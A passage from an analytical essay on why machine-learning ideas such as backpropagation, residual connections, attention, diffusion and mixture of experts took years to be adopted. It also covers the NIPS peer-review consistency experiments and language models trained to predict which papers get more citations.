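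Recognising photographs was much further out of reach. AlexNet needs roughly 700 million multiplications to process one picture, against 64,000 for the digit network, and its training involved processing about 108 million pictures, counting repeats. Training it therefore took about seven million times as much calculation as training the digit network, and would have taken nearly 60,000 years on the Sun workstation. With full hindsight, LeCun's group could have cut its errors on digits by more than half in 1989, but it could not have produced the result on photographs that vision researchers were asking for.

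### Hinton's four problems

In lectures, Hinton has listed four things that were wrong with neural networks in 1986. The labelled datasets were too small, the computers were too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong non-linearity (the function each unit applies to its input). The last two look like needless delays, because changing them takes a line or two of code and any student with a workstation could have tried it.

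Karpathy's rebuild suggests that the student would not have noticed much. When he replaced tanh with ReLU in the original network and changed nothing else, he found no substantial gain. LeCun's group had already scaled the starting weights according to the number of inputs to each unit, so by 1989 at least one laboratory had largely dealt with the problem of setting them.

Both choices matter because of the shrinking error signal that the LSTM was designed to prevent, which in an image network shrinks from layer to layer instead of from step to step. Let $g$ be the factor by which each layer multiplies the signal. A tanh unit with a large input sits on the flat part of its curve, where $g$ is close to zero, and badly scaled weights either push units onto the flat part or shrink the signal directly. After $L$ layers the signal has changed by

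$$g^L.$$

With $g = 0.5$, four layers shrink the signal to a sixteenth of its size, and larger training steps can make up for that. Twenty layers shrink it to about a millionth, and the earliest layers learn almost nothing. A better non-linearity and better starting weights therefore help most in networks deeper than almost anyone was training in 1989.

Karpathy compared error rates, so he could have missed a gain in speed. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported in 2012 that a four-layer network learned several times faster with ReLU than with tanh. A careful experimenter might have noticed that speedup in 1989 and gone on to try a deep network. Training twenty layers of a given size takes about five times as much computation as training four, so the run would have taken roughly two weeks. But with 7,291 tiny images, the deeper network may well have recognised digits no better than the shallow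 one, leaving the experimenter with a way to train deep networks but no reason to use them.

| Problem in 1986 | Could cheap experiments have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Too few labelled examples | In part. Shifted images removed more errors than any other change to the training, but they are no substitute for a million labelled photographs |
| Slow computers | No |
| Poor starting weights | Yes, and LeCun's group had largely done it by 1989 |
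| Wrong non-linearity | Yes, but with little visible benefit in a small network |

The field found the most valuable of these fixes fairly soon. By 1998, nine years after the network that Karpathy rebuilt, LeCun's group was training LeNet-5 on artificially distorted digits. Dropout, which removed fewer errors from the rebuilt network than distortion did, was not introduced until 2012.

### GPT-3.5 in 2018

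Nobody has done a reconstruction of this kind for a large language model, but John Schulman has given an opinion on how it would turn out. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and led the work on training with human feedback that produced ChatGPT. In a December 2025 episode of Cursor's podcast, *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*, he estimated that a few people with full hindsight could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so his estimate implies that lack of knowledge accounted for three or four years of the delay.

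John Schulman knows this work very well, but this is his judgement, not an experimental result, and the argument he gave for it is thin. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a profile that collects his remarks, records that he pointed to nanoGPT, a program for training small GPT-style models that one person wrote and that runs on one machine. nanoGPT shows how little code the method needs, but not how much compute a GPT-3.5-level model would have needed in 2018.

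A rough calculation suggests that the chips were available, though not to a few people on their own. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Nvidia's V100, on sale since 2017, has a peak of about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ low-precision operations a second. If each chip sustained a third of that, 1,000 of them would have needed about three months. Summit, an American supercomputer that opened in 2018, had more than 27,000 V100s. A team that already knew Chinchilla's rule could perhaps have matched GPT-3 with a seventh of the compute, in under two weeks. TeamDay concludes from Schulman's remark that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not compute. The calculation supports this only for a team that could borrow a thousand GPUs. It also leaves out the people needed to write and rate the answers used in the final stage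 of training.

Schulman does not think every old project would have worked at the time, even with hindsight. OpenAI's Universe was an early attempt to train one agent on a large collection of video games and web tasks. He still considers the idea deeply correct, but thinks it came perhaps a decade too early, because the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalise. If he is right about both, OpenAI in its first years had one idea held back by a lack of insight and another held back by weak models, and its staff had no obvious way to tell which was which.

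Stephen Merity, an independent researcher, made a related claim in *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019). He wrote that what needs a cluster of machines one year needs only a consumer machine the next, because once people know something is possible, there are usually far more efficient ways to do it. He added that this was not certain, since methods become efficient only if the community aims for efficiency.

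Merity imagined a history in which nobody had published the Transformer, and improved an LSTM on a single GPU in his flat. The test was to predict the next character in a large sample of Wikipedia, scored in bits per character, where lower is better. His LSTM scored 1.330. Adding a single attention head, a component that lets the network look back at earlier text, lowered the score to 1.076 after about twelve and a half hours of training. A Transformer with fewer weights and 160 attention heads scored 1.06, and the best he listed scored 0.99.

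He asked what would have happened if the field had seen this experiment two years earlier. The parts existed, since his attention head resembled methods from 2016 and 2017. But the Transformer's success had shown everyone how much attention was worth, and he borrowed another of his layers from it. He also trained the version without attention using settings tuned for the version with it, which exaggerates the difference between them. And his model, with 52 million weights, is too small to rebut the finding of Gundlach and colleagues that the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows.

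Later figures support Merity's prediction that training would get cheaper more than his prediction of how fast. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. By January 2026, a better-scoring model cost about $73 to train, using one eight-GPU machine for three hours, though that machine is still far from a consumer one. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. If compute prices halved every 2.5 years over that time, cheaper hardware explains a factor of seven, and better methods, data and software explain the remaining factor of more than 80. Neither price includes the experimental runs used to find the recipe.

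### The cost of finding the recipe

The main objection to all of these reconstructions is that they leave out the search for changes that work. Karpathy knew before he began that dropout, AdamW and shifted images work. He describes about ten variants of the 1989 network, and half of them helped. A researcher in 1989 would have had to pick those few changes out of hundreds of plausible ones, and Gwern argued that nobody would have funded the failures.

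Hindsight also makes the path to an idea look more direct than it was. In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, a tutorial proposal on his website, Gwern sketches a path to the Transformer in which each step fixes a visible flaw in the previous one. It starts by counting short word sequences, turns words into lists of numbers so that similar words can share evidence, slides a small network along the text, and then uses the text itself to determine which words should influence each other. Nobody followed this path, and one of its steps, MLP-Mixer, appeared in 2021, four years after the Transformer. Gwern writes that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error, and concedes that the last jump to attention is not obvious even in his version.

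Experiments were slow. According to Hugging Face, researchers at Bell Labs in 1993 could need up to three weeks of computing to test one change to LeNet on 60,000 samples. At that rate, 30 tests on one machine would take 21 months, and 1,000 would take more than 57 years. Writing the code was also slow. LeCun's group had network-building software that Léon Bottou and LeCun had written in Lisp, and Karpathy found it surprisingly similar to modern tools, but most other groups had nothing like it. LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

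A short calculation turns the number of runs into years of delay. Suppose that compute prices halve every 2.5 years and that a laboratory's budget stays fixed. If the laboratory can afford one run today, it can afford $N$ runs once the price has fallen $N$-fold, which takes

$$t = 2.5\,\log_2 N$$

years. If finding the recipe takes 1,000 runs, search becomes affordable about 25 years after a single run does. If it takes 30 runs, the wait is about 12 years.

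The assumed rate is roughly realistic. Karpathy's laptop was about 3,000 times as fast as the Sun workstation from 33 years earlier, a doubling every 2.9 years, though this compares speed, not price. The fixed budget is much less realistic once people start to believe in a method. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year because developers spend more and also pay less per operation. The last column of the table uses this growth rate.

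| Runs needed to find the recipe | Wait with a fixed budget (years) | Wait when compute grows 4.1-fold a year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 24.9 | 4.9 |

On these assumptions, the same search would take 25 years for a neglected method and five for a fashionable one. This may partly explain why the lag was more than twenty years for convolutional networks, while Schulman's estimate for GPT-3.5 implies only three or four. A 25-year wait from 1989 would end in 2014, close to AlexNet, but this is not evidence for the calculation, because the figure of 1,000 runs is assumed and nobody counted the real ones.

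Better judgement shortens the wait by reducing the number of runs needed. Going from 1,000 runs to 30 saves almost 13 years with a fixed budget, and about two and a half years when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. With a fixed budget, each halving of the number of runs saves 2.5 years, whether it goes from 1,000 to 500 or from 30 to 15. Slightly better judgement therefore saves little time, and saving a decade requires avoiding about fifteen out of every sixteen runs.

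Smaller trial runs also shorten the wait. If each of 1,000 trials uses 1% of the compute of the full run, the search and the final run together use as much compute as 11 full runs, and the wait falls from 25 years to less than nine. Researchers at Bell Labs trained candidates on small subsets of the data and assumed that the winner would also win on the full set, an assumption that Hugging Face's post calls a mistake. A 1993 paper from the laboratory proposed predicting a classifier's performance on the full set from its results on small ones, a forerunner of the curves that Hestness and colleagues plotted in 2017. If a method's advantage appears only at full size, the trials have to be full-sized too, and the wait goes back to 25 years.

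Fashion also affects how long the search takes, because it changes how many groups share the work. Ten groups that publish their failures as well as their successes need 100 runs each to cover 1,000. If nine of them leave for SVMs, the remaining group has to do all 1,000 and waits another eight years. Sharing reduces the work by less than this if groups publish only their successes, because they then repeat one another's failures.

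Writing code faster does not change the number of runs. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked why AI might fail to transform the world by 2036. Schulman replied that a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive. Progress is then limited by whatever the model does worse, including tasks where its judgement is weaker or it cannot check itself well enough. By the arithmetic above, an agent that launches the same 1,000 runs as a human team saves the team's time but uses just as much compute. It shortens the 25 years only if it chooses its runs better than the team would.

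## What five ideas waited for

Counting trial runs measures how much effort a search takes, but not what the search had to find. The histories of backpropagation, residual connections, attention, diffusion models and mixture of experts are detailed enough to show this. Each idea waited for some mix of hardware, data, another research result, and the interest of people who could have used it.

### Backpropagation

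Training needs the gradient, which lists how much the error changes when each weight moves slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient from one forward run and one backward run of the network. According to *Backpropagation in the Simply Typed Lambda-calculus with Linear Negation* (2019), the backward run visits each connection once, so the amount of computation does not depend on how many numbers the gradient contains. The obvious alternative is to nudge one weight, run the network again, and repeat for every weight. LeCun's 1989 digit network had 9,760 weights and took three days to train with backpropagation. If a backward run takes as long as a forward one, nudging the weights one at a time would have taken about 40 years.

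Backpropagation came from people who were not working on neural networks. Control theorists had its essence around 1960, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) says the full method probably first appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis on rounding errors. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that the thesis included FORTRAN code but did not mention neural networks. The survey credits Paul Werbos with a preliminary discussion of networks in 1974 and the first efficient application to them in 1981. One doctoral thesis, *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), speculates without evidence that Werbos held back because funding and interest in AI had collapsed.

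A small experiment could have joined the two halves in 1970. The symmetry network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained in 1986 had 17 weights, counting one constant for each unit, and training went through its 64 patterns 1,425 times. At about 100 operations per pattern, that is about 9 million operations, which the CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, could have done in a few seconds. The experimenter would also have needed to replace the on-off units then in common use with units that follow a smooth curve, because a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere and passes no error signal back.

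Backpropagation therefore went unrecognised for lack of interest. Few people were still working on neural networks by 1970, and they had no reason to read a thesis on rounding errors. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton confirmed in an interview published in 2018 that many people had invented backpropagation before him, and he attributed the success of the 1986 paper to its use in psychology. His group had shown that a network could form its own internal representations, which interested psychologists.

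The 16 years between Linnainmaa's 1970 work and Rumelhart's 1986 paper on training neural networks with backpropagation probably did not delay AlexNet much, because computer vision still needed chips and image datasets that arrived decades later.

### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Instead of computing $y = F(x)$, the layer computes

$$y = x + F(x).$$

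A plain layer with slope $f$ multiplies the error signal passing back through it by $f$, which is why the signal fades in deep networks. Adding the layer's input to its output changes this factor to $1 + f$, so a layer that has learned nothing yet passes the signal on unchanged.

Sepp Hochreiter proposed the equivalent for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, in his 1991 diploma thesis, and the LSTM's memory cell uses it. It took until May 2015 for the trick to move from steps in time to layers in depth. That month Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, described a design that mixes the two paths with a learned gate $T$, which takes values between 0 and 1:

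$$y = T(x)\,F(x) + \bigl(1 - T(x)\bigr)\,x.$$

In *Training Very Deep Networks*, the same three researchers reported training hundreds of layers with simple gradient descent. But the signal could fade again if a gate learned to close the direct path, so the gates' starting values had to be chosen carefully. In December 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published ResNet, which drops the gates and adds each block's input to its output. They had won that year's ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57% by combining several such networks, the deepest with 152 layers. Residual connections became standard within about a year.

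Kaiming He and colleagues also ran a small experiment that shows what residual connections had been waiting for. On CIFAR-10, a plain network of 56 layers did worse than one of 20 layers, even on the pictures it had trained on, so overfitting could not be the cause. With residual connections, the deeper network did better. This problem doesn't appear in networks of four layers. Judging by LeCun's digit network, training the 56-layer version would have taken about 800 years on his group's 1989 workstation. One of the graphics cards behind AlexNet, which went on sale in 2010, could probably have done it in less than a day. A small test could therefore have led anyone who suspected that depth was the problem to the idea about five years earlier.

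Theory would not have led researchers to these two designs. Even after both worked, researchers disagreed about why. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* proposes that groups of layers refine a single estimate, challenging the usual view that each layer computes a more abstract feature.

### Attention and the Transformer

The essay *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) introduces attention as a way of guessing: given stored pairs of inputs and outputs, estimate the output for a new input. In a Transformer, each word supplies a query $q$, which the network compares with a key $k_i$ for every word in view. The result is an average of the stored values $v_i$, weighted by how well the keys match:

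$$o = \sum_i \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}\; v_i.$$

If two words have match scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight. (The Transformer also rescales the scores, which keeps training stable.)

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to translation in September 2014. Earlier neural translators compressed a whole sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, whereas attention let the network look back at the original words. Lotfi and colleagues credit computational linguists, who had kept their own conferences and standards for decades and had long studied how words in one language correspond to words in another.

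Bahdanau's system was still built around a recurrent network. Two groups came close to removing it in 2016. Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without recurrence and beat recurrent models at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their network was shallow and suited only to that task. Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues let a text attend to itself, but inside an LSTM, which is a recurrent network. In May 2017, Facebook researchers published a translator that replaced recurrence with convolutions, five weeks before Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the Transformer.

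Every layer of a Transformer uses a residual connection, which dates from 2015 in this form, and layer normalisation, which dates from July 2016. The Transformer followed 11 months later. Hardware did not delay it for long. The smaller Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight P100 GPUs, and eight of the K40s on sale in 2014 would have taken about 31 hours, by the speeds that Vaswani and colleagues assumed for each chip. In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, Gwern adds that small models would not have made GPT-3's ability to learn from examples look likely.

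### Whether someone else would soon have found it

In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about how much single ideas matter, and the Transformer became their main test case. Christiano thinks progress comes mostly from small steps, and that big jumps get rarer as more people in a field look for them. He described the Transformer's history as roughly "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention". Yudkowsky expects more jumps as big as the Transformer. He thinks old methods stop improving no matter how much compute they get, and that few researchers are paid to look for replacements.

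The Transformer paper seemed to show a reduction in compute of about 100 times for English to German translation and 10 times for English to French, and Christiano at first said a jump that large counted against his view. Then a reader rechecked the figures and got reductions ranging from none to more than 300 times, depending on the comparison. The smaller Transformer beat a combination of Google's older networks on German with about 1/55 of their compute, but it scored below several older single networks on French.

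Commenters disagreed about what would have happened without Transformers. One held that the answer was already visible because recurrent networks had stalled at around 100 million weights, so a lab would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, seen it fail, and stopped. The reply was that this depends on what other researchers would have done next, since attention attached to LSTMs was already popular by 2017. A history in which nobody had noticed attention would look very different from one in which people used it everywhere but kept the LSTM.

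The evidence favours a different side in each of these disputes. The measured gap between LSTMs and Transformers suggests that recurrent networks would have fallen badly behind. On timing, the three near misses in the preceding year make it likely that somebody else would have found an attention-only network, probably within a year or two. A delay of that length would have mattered little in 2017, when the largest training runs were still small.

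### Schmidhuber's claims from 1991

Schmidhuber dates much of this far earlier. He told The Nomad Magazine that in 1991 he built a network on the same principles as today's Transformers. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) gives a timeline for residual connections and points out that they are the subject of this century's most cited scientific article. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter post by akmaier written with AI support, reports that Schmidhuber published a longer essay in June 2026 tracing Transformers, residual learning and several other methods to his Munich group in 1991. By his account, the first kind of Transformer came 26 years before Google's, and residual learning came 24 years before ResNet.

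The mathematics behind the attention claim is sound. Leave out the exponentials and the division in the formula above, and attention becomes

$$o = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Bigl(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Bigr) q = W q.$$

The network can add each word's contribution to a matrix $W$ and then apply $W$ to the query. In March 1991 Schmidhuber described a slow network that learns to write the weights of a fast one in this way. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber spelled out the equivalence.

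But the parts left out matter, because $W$ has a fixed size. With keys of 64 numbers, at most 64 words can have keys that don't interfere with one another, whereas the exponentials let a Transformer pick one word out of thousands. Akmaier argues more generally that an idea in a 1991 report is a long way from a method that works reliably at scale, and that Vaswani and colleagues found the particular combination that did. Akmaier also defends the early work, since compute in 1991 was far too expensive to test it at scale. On the 1989 workstation, training even the smaller Transformer would have taken roughly 400,000 years.

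Schmidhuber thinks the inventor should get credit for inventing a method and the populariser for popularising it, which seems fair. But that doesn't mean the field wasted 26 years. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, recalls that few people were interested at the time, but interest alone could not have turned his fast weights into a useful translator. Residual connections are a stronger case of avoidable delay, because his group's LSTM put the same principle to practical use in the 1990s.

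### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to make images by removing noise. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 to about 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the last image is almost pure noise. The network learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and works backwards.

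Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea of diffusion models in March 2015, borrowing it from the physics of systems out of equilibrium, and released their code. Few people followed it up. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes, gave sharper pictures and drew most of the interest. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon revived the approach in 2019 with a related method that required choosing many settings by hand. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published the version that others adopted, and by 2022 diffusion was the usual way to generate images.

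Ho and colleagues changed what the network predicts and how they score it. Earlier theory had the network predict the slightly cleaner image at each step. They had it predict the noise, which carries the same information, and trained it on the plain squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's guess. The theory attaches a weight to each step, and with their settings the tenth step counts about 13 times as much as the 500th. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, so the network put more of its effort into the noisier steps, which fix the overall shape of a picture.

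On CIFAR-10 this cut the standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17. The other common measure, the number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value, got slightly worse, rising from 3.70 to 3.75. A researcher or agent that ranked methods by the second measure, which the 2015 work had used, would have rejected the improvement.

They also borrowed a better network, the U-Net, which biomedical researchers had published in May 2015 for outlining cells. It shrinks an image through a series of layers and enlarges it again, with connections that carry fine detail straight across. That suits noise prediction, where the output has to line up with the input pixel for pixel. Ho and colleagues added attention layers and used the Transformer's position encoding to give the network the noise level of its input.

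Training the diffusion model on CIFAR-10 took under 11 hours on hardware comparable to eight V100s. Eight good consumer cards from 2015 would have needed a day or two. The U-Net and the simpler loss were both feasible that year, so a small experiment could have supplied most of what was missing. The attention layers would have had to come later, and it isn't clear how much the result depended on them. Of the five ideas, diffusion is the clearest case of a good method that too few people were trying to improve.

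### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each should contribute to a given input:

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,f_i(x).$$

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the mixture of experts in 1991. They tested it on telling vowels apart, and different experts took over different parts of the task. Every expert ran on every input, so the design saved no computation.

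The modern use depends on running only a few experts. If the gate sets most of the $g_i$ to zero, the model can skip those experts, so its size can grow without a matching rise in computation. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google showed this convincingly in January 2017, with language models of up to 137 billion weights. An expert that gets more inputs learns faster, so the gate sends it still more and the rest go unused. To prevent this, they added a penalty for uneven use. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion weights in 2021 with one expert per token, and by about 2024 many leading developers had adopted the design. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so training on a token takes about an eighteenth of the computation it would if every weight ran.

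A mixture of experts saves computation by running only part of a network for each input, but in 1991 there was no computation worth saving. Datasets were so small that extra weights mostly led to overfitting, and a network that fits on one machine gains little from having parts switched off. The idea needed huge collections of text, models too large to run in full, and fast links between chips, because each token has to travel to the chip that holds its expert. No small experiment on the hardware of the time could have supplied these. At most, a small test could have found the penalty that balances work across experts, years before anyone had a use for it.

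Its value is still in dispute. Published estimates of its compute-equivalent gain differ widely, and Christiano did not count it as a big jump because he thought the gain was too small.

### Delays before and after 2012

| Idea | First statement | First convincing result | Wide adoption | Lag in years | What was missing | Could a small experiment on period hardware have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
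| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 2013 | 43 | Interest, then hardware and data | The 1986 result, yes; adoption in vision, no |
| Residual connections | 1991 | 2015 | 2016 | 25 | Hardware for deep networks, then interest | Yes, from about 2010 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2024 | 33 | Hardware and data, then balanced gates | No |
| Attention | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 | 5 | Other research results | Yes, from about 2016 |
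| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 | A simpler loss, a better network and interest | Mostly, from 2015 |

The three ideas first stated before 2012 took 34 years on average to be recognised, and the two stated later took 6. The starting dates are uncertain, so this is weak evidence that the field has learned to recognise good ideas faster. Schmidhuber dates attention to 1991, which makes its lag 28 years and leaves diffusion as the only idea first stated after 2012. If residual connections are instead dated to Highway Networks, their lag is one year.

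The long delays also overlap, because backpropagation, residual connections and mixture of experts all waited for chips that could train large networks. They are closer to one long delay with three starting points than to three separate failures to notice an idea.

If the speed-up is real, one explanation is that there are more researchers. Submissions to NIPS rose from roughly 1,500 in 2012 to 9,500 in 2020, and a crowded field should produce near misses like those before the Transformer. A second explanation is that compute budgets grew. This clearly mattered for mixture of experts, but much less for attention and diffusion, whose decisive tests could have run on a few graphics cards several years earlier. The third is shared code. Lotfi and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who credits shared data, shared code and open contests with making methods easier to compare. They also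 quote Benjamin Recht, who replied that such a field pursues goals where it can make step-by-step progress and ignores the others.

All of these grew at once, so five cases can't separate their effects. Diffusion shows that together they were not enough. In 2015 the field had plenty of people, good GPUs and Sohl-Dickstein's code, but the method got little attention for five years while most people working on image generation improved GANs. This fits Recht's description better than Donoho's. Adding researchers shortens the wait for ideas close to what everyone is already working on, as attention was for machine translation researchers, but helps much less with other ideas.

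The recent delays may also look short because of when people count them. An idea from 2015 can only appear in a table like this if the field adopted it within 11 years, while one from 1991 had 35. Suppose that lags are random, with the same average $\mu$ in every period. Among ideas recognised within $T$ years, the average lag is then

$$\mu - \frac{T}{e^{T/\mu} - 1}.$$

With $\mu = 25$ and $T = 11$, this gives 5.1 years, close to the 5 and 7 in the table, even though the calculation assumes that recognition has not become faster. The table cannot rule out that assumption, because people chose all five ideas after they had succeeded. If lags still average 25 years, about two-thirds of the ideas from 2015 that will eventually matter have yet to be recognised.

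## Whether reviewers or models can pick valuable ideas early

Finding any valuable ideas from 2015 that are still unrecognised means telling them apart from the many that deserve to stay obscure. Peer reviewers make a similar judgement each year when they choose which new papers a conference should present. If nobody can know an idea's value in advance, even well-informed reviewers should be bad at predicting it, whereas if the field mostly neglects good ideas, careful readers should be able to find some of them.

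### Two committees for the same paper

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran as programme chairs of the 2014 NIPS conference, now NeurIPS. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees. The reviewers did not know which papers were being reviewed twice. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe repeating the experiment in 2021 with five times as many papers.

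| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Two committees that each accept a share $p$ of papers at random disagree on a share $2p(1-p)$, which is 35.1% when $p = 0.227$. Real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. The 2021 disagreement rate counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate rises to 26.6%, close to the 2014 result.

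The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special notice and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Picking outstanding papers is closer to spotting a future breakthrough than deciding which papers get a poster is, although the chairs also considered how many people a talk would interest.

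Some disagreements between the committees were less serious than they look. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers on which they had disagreed, and 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

### What review scores predicted

Disagreement shows that reviewers are noisy, but a noisy judge can still be right more often than not. Cortes and Lawrence therefore compared the 2014 scores with the citations that each paper had gathered seven years later. They first modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gave paper $i$ as

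$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j},$$

where $f_i$ is the part that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed the generosity term, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion had a variance of 1.27. Half of the variation in a typical score was therefore one person's opinion.

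For the 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citations (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). The researchers also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

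Selection explains part of the difference between the two correlations, 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.05 among accepted ones. Accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference takes the top quarter, the 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.3 across all submissions and about 0.15 among accepted papers. The measured 0.05 is two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers probably were worse at ranking strong papers than weak ones, though the raw difference exaggerates how much worse.

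The 2014 form had a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. The answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, which is small but unlikely to be chance. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects how clearly the paper was written, and clear papers may be easier to cite.

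### The reviews of generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs, which later drew attention away from diffusion models. NIPS accepted the paper and published its three reviews. The first reviewer recommended acceptance but found the work preliminary, with primitive theory and basic experiments. The second liked the idea, asked how it differed from a method Schmidhuber published in 1992, and concluded that the paper "may not yet be quite strong enough for NIPS". The third called it an interesting step towards fast generative models, but expected training to be hard to get right and wanted results on real tasks. Goodfellow's team replied that recent papers in the area had used similar small datasets, and that theirs had added CIFAR-10.

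Lotfi and colleagues use this case to argue that benchmark results could not show the value of the GAN framework, which became one of the most cited works in machine learning. The reviews support a more modest claim, that the reviewers saw promise in the idea but had no way to tell how much. All three found it interesting, and their complaints were fair, since GANs did prove hard to train. The conference accepted the paper anyway, so the reviews did not delay it.

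The case also shows how much an assessment of a reviewer's judgment depends on when it is made. Judged by citations, a reviewer who praised GANs in 2014 and ignored diffusion in 2015 would have looked excellent until about 2020 and much less impressive by 2022.

### Models trained on citations

A language model can read far more papers than a reviewer can, and it can learn from how often they were later cited. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed 720,341 training pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. The model saw their titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasoned in writing and chose the paper it expected to have more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise.

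Each pair was tested twice, with the order of the papers swapped, and an answer counted only if it was right both times. A model that always picks the first paper therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average. A model that picks the same paper in both orders, but whose choice is unrelated to the right answer, scores 50% on average.

| Model | Pairs from the same period as training | Pairs from 2025 |
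|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 82.7% | 83.1% |

GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% on the first set without this training. The trained models also improved at predicting review scores at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and at comparing papers matched by topic. The gain held on papers that appeared after the underlying models were released, so memory of those papers can't explain it.

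The accuracy is impressive, but the task is easier than the one a funder or a research agent faces. Tong and colleagues left out papers with similar citation counts, so each pair has a clear winner. They also used a trained judge to reward a second model for proposing ideas. Three other language models rated its proposals above those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time, but nobody ran the proposed experiments.

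*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) extends the approach by proposing that models learn from records of which journals published which papers. It reports that leading models judged papers at close to chance without such training.

### Why early citations are a poor reward

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever be expected to receive, and in practice they count citations over $N$ years:

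$$I_N(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)],$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$. Consider a paper that gathers 20 citations every year, and another that gathers one a year for ten years and then 100 a year. After five years the first leads by 100 to 5. The second overtakes it only after about 12.4 years. Any label that someone collects before then teaches the model to prefer the first paper, and more training examples would only teach it the same preference more firmly.

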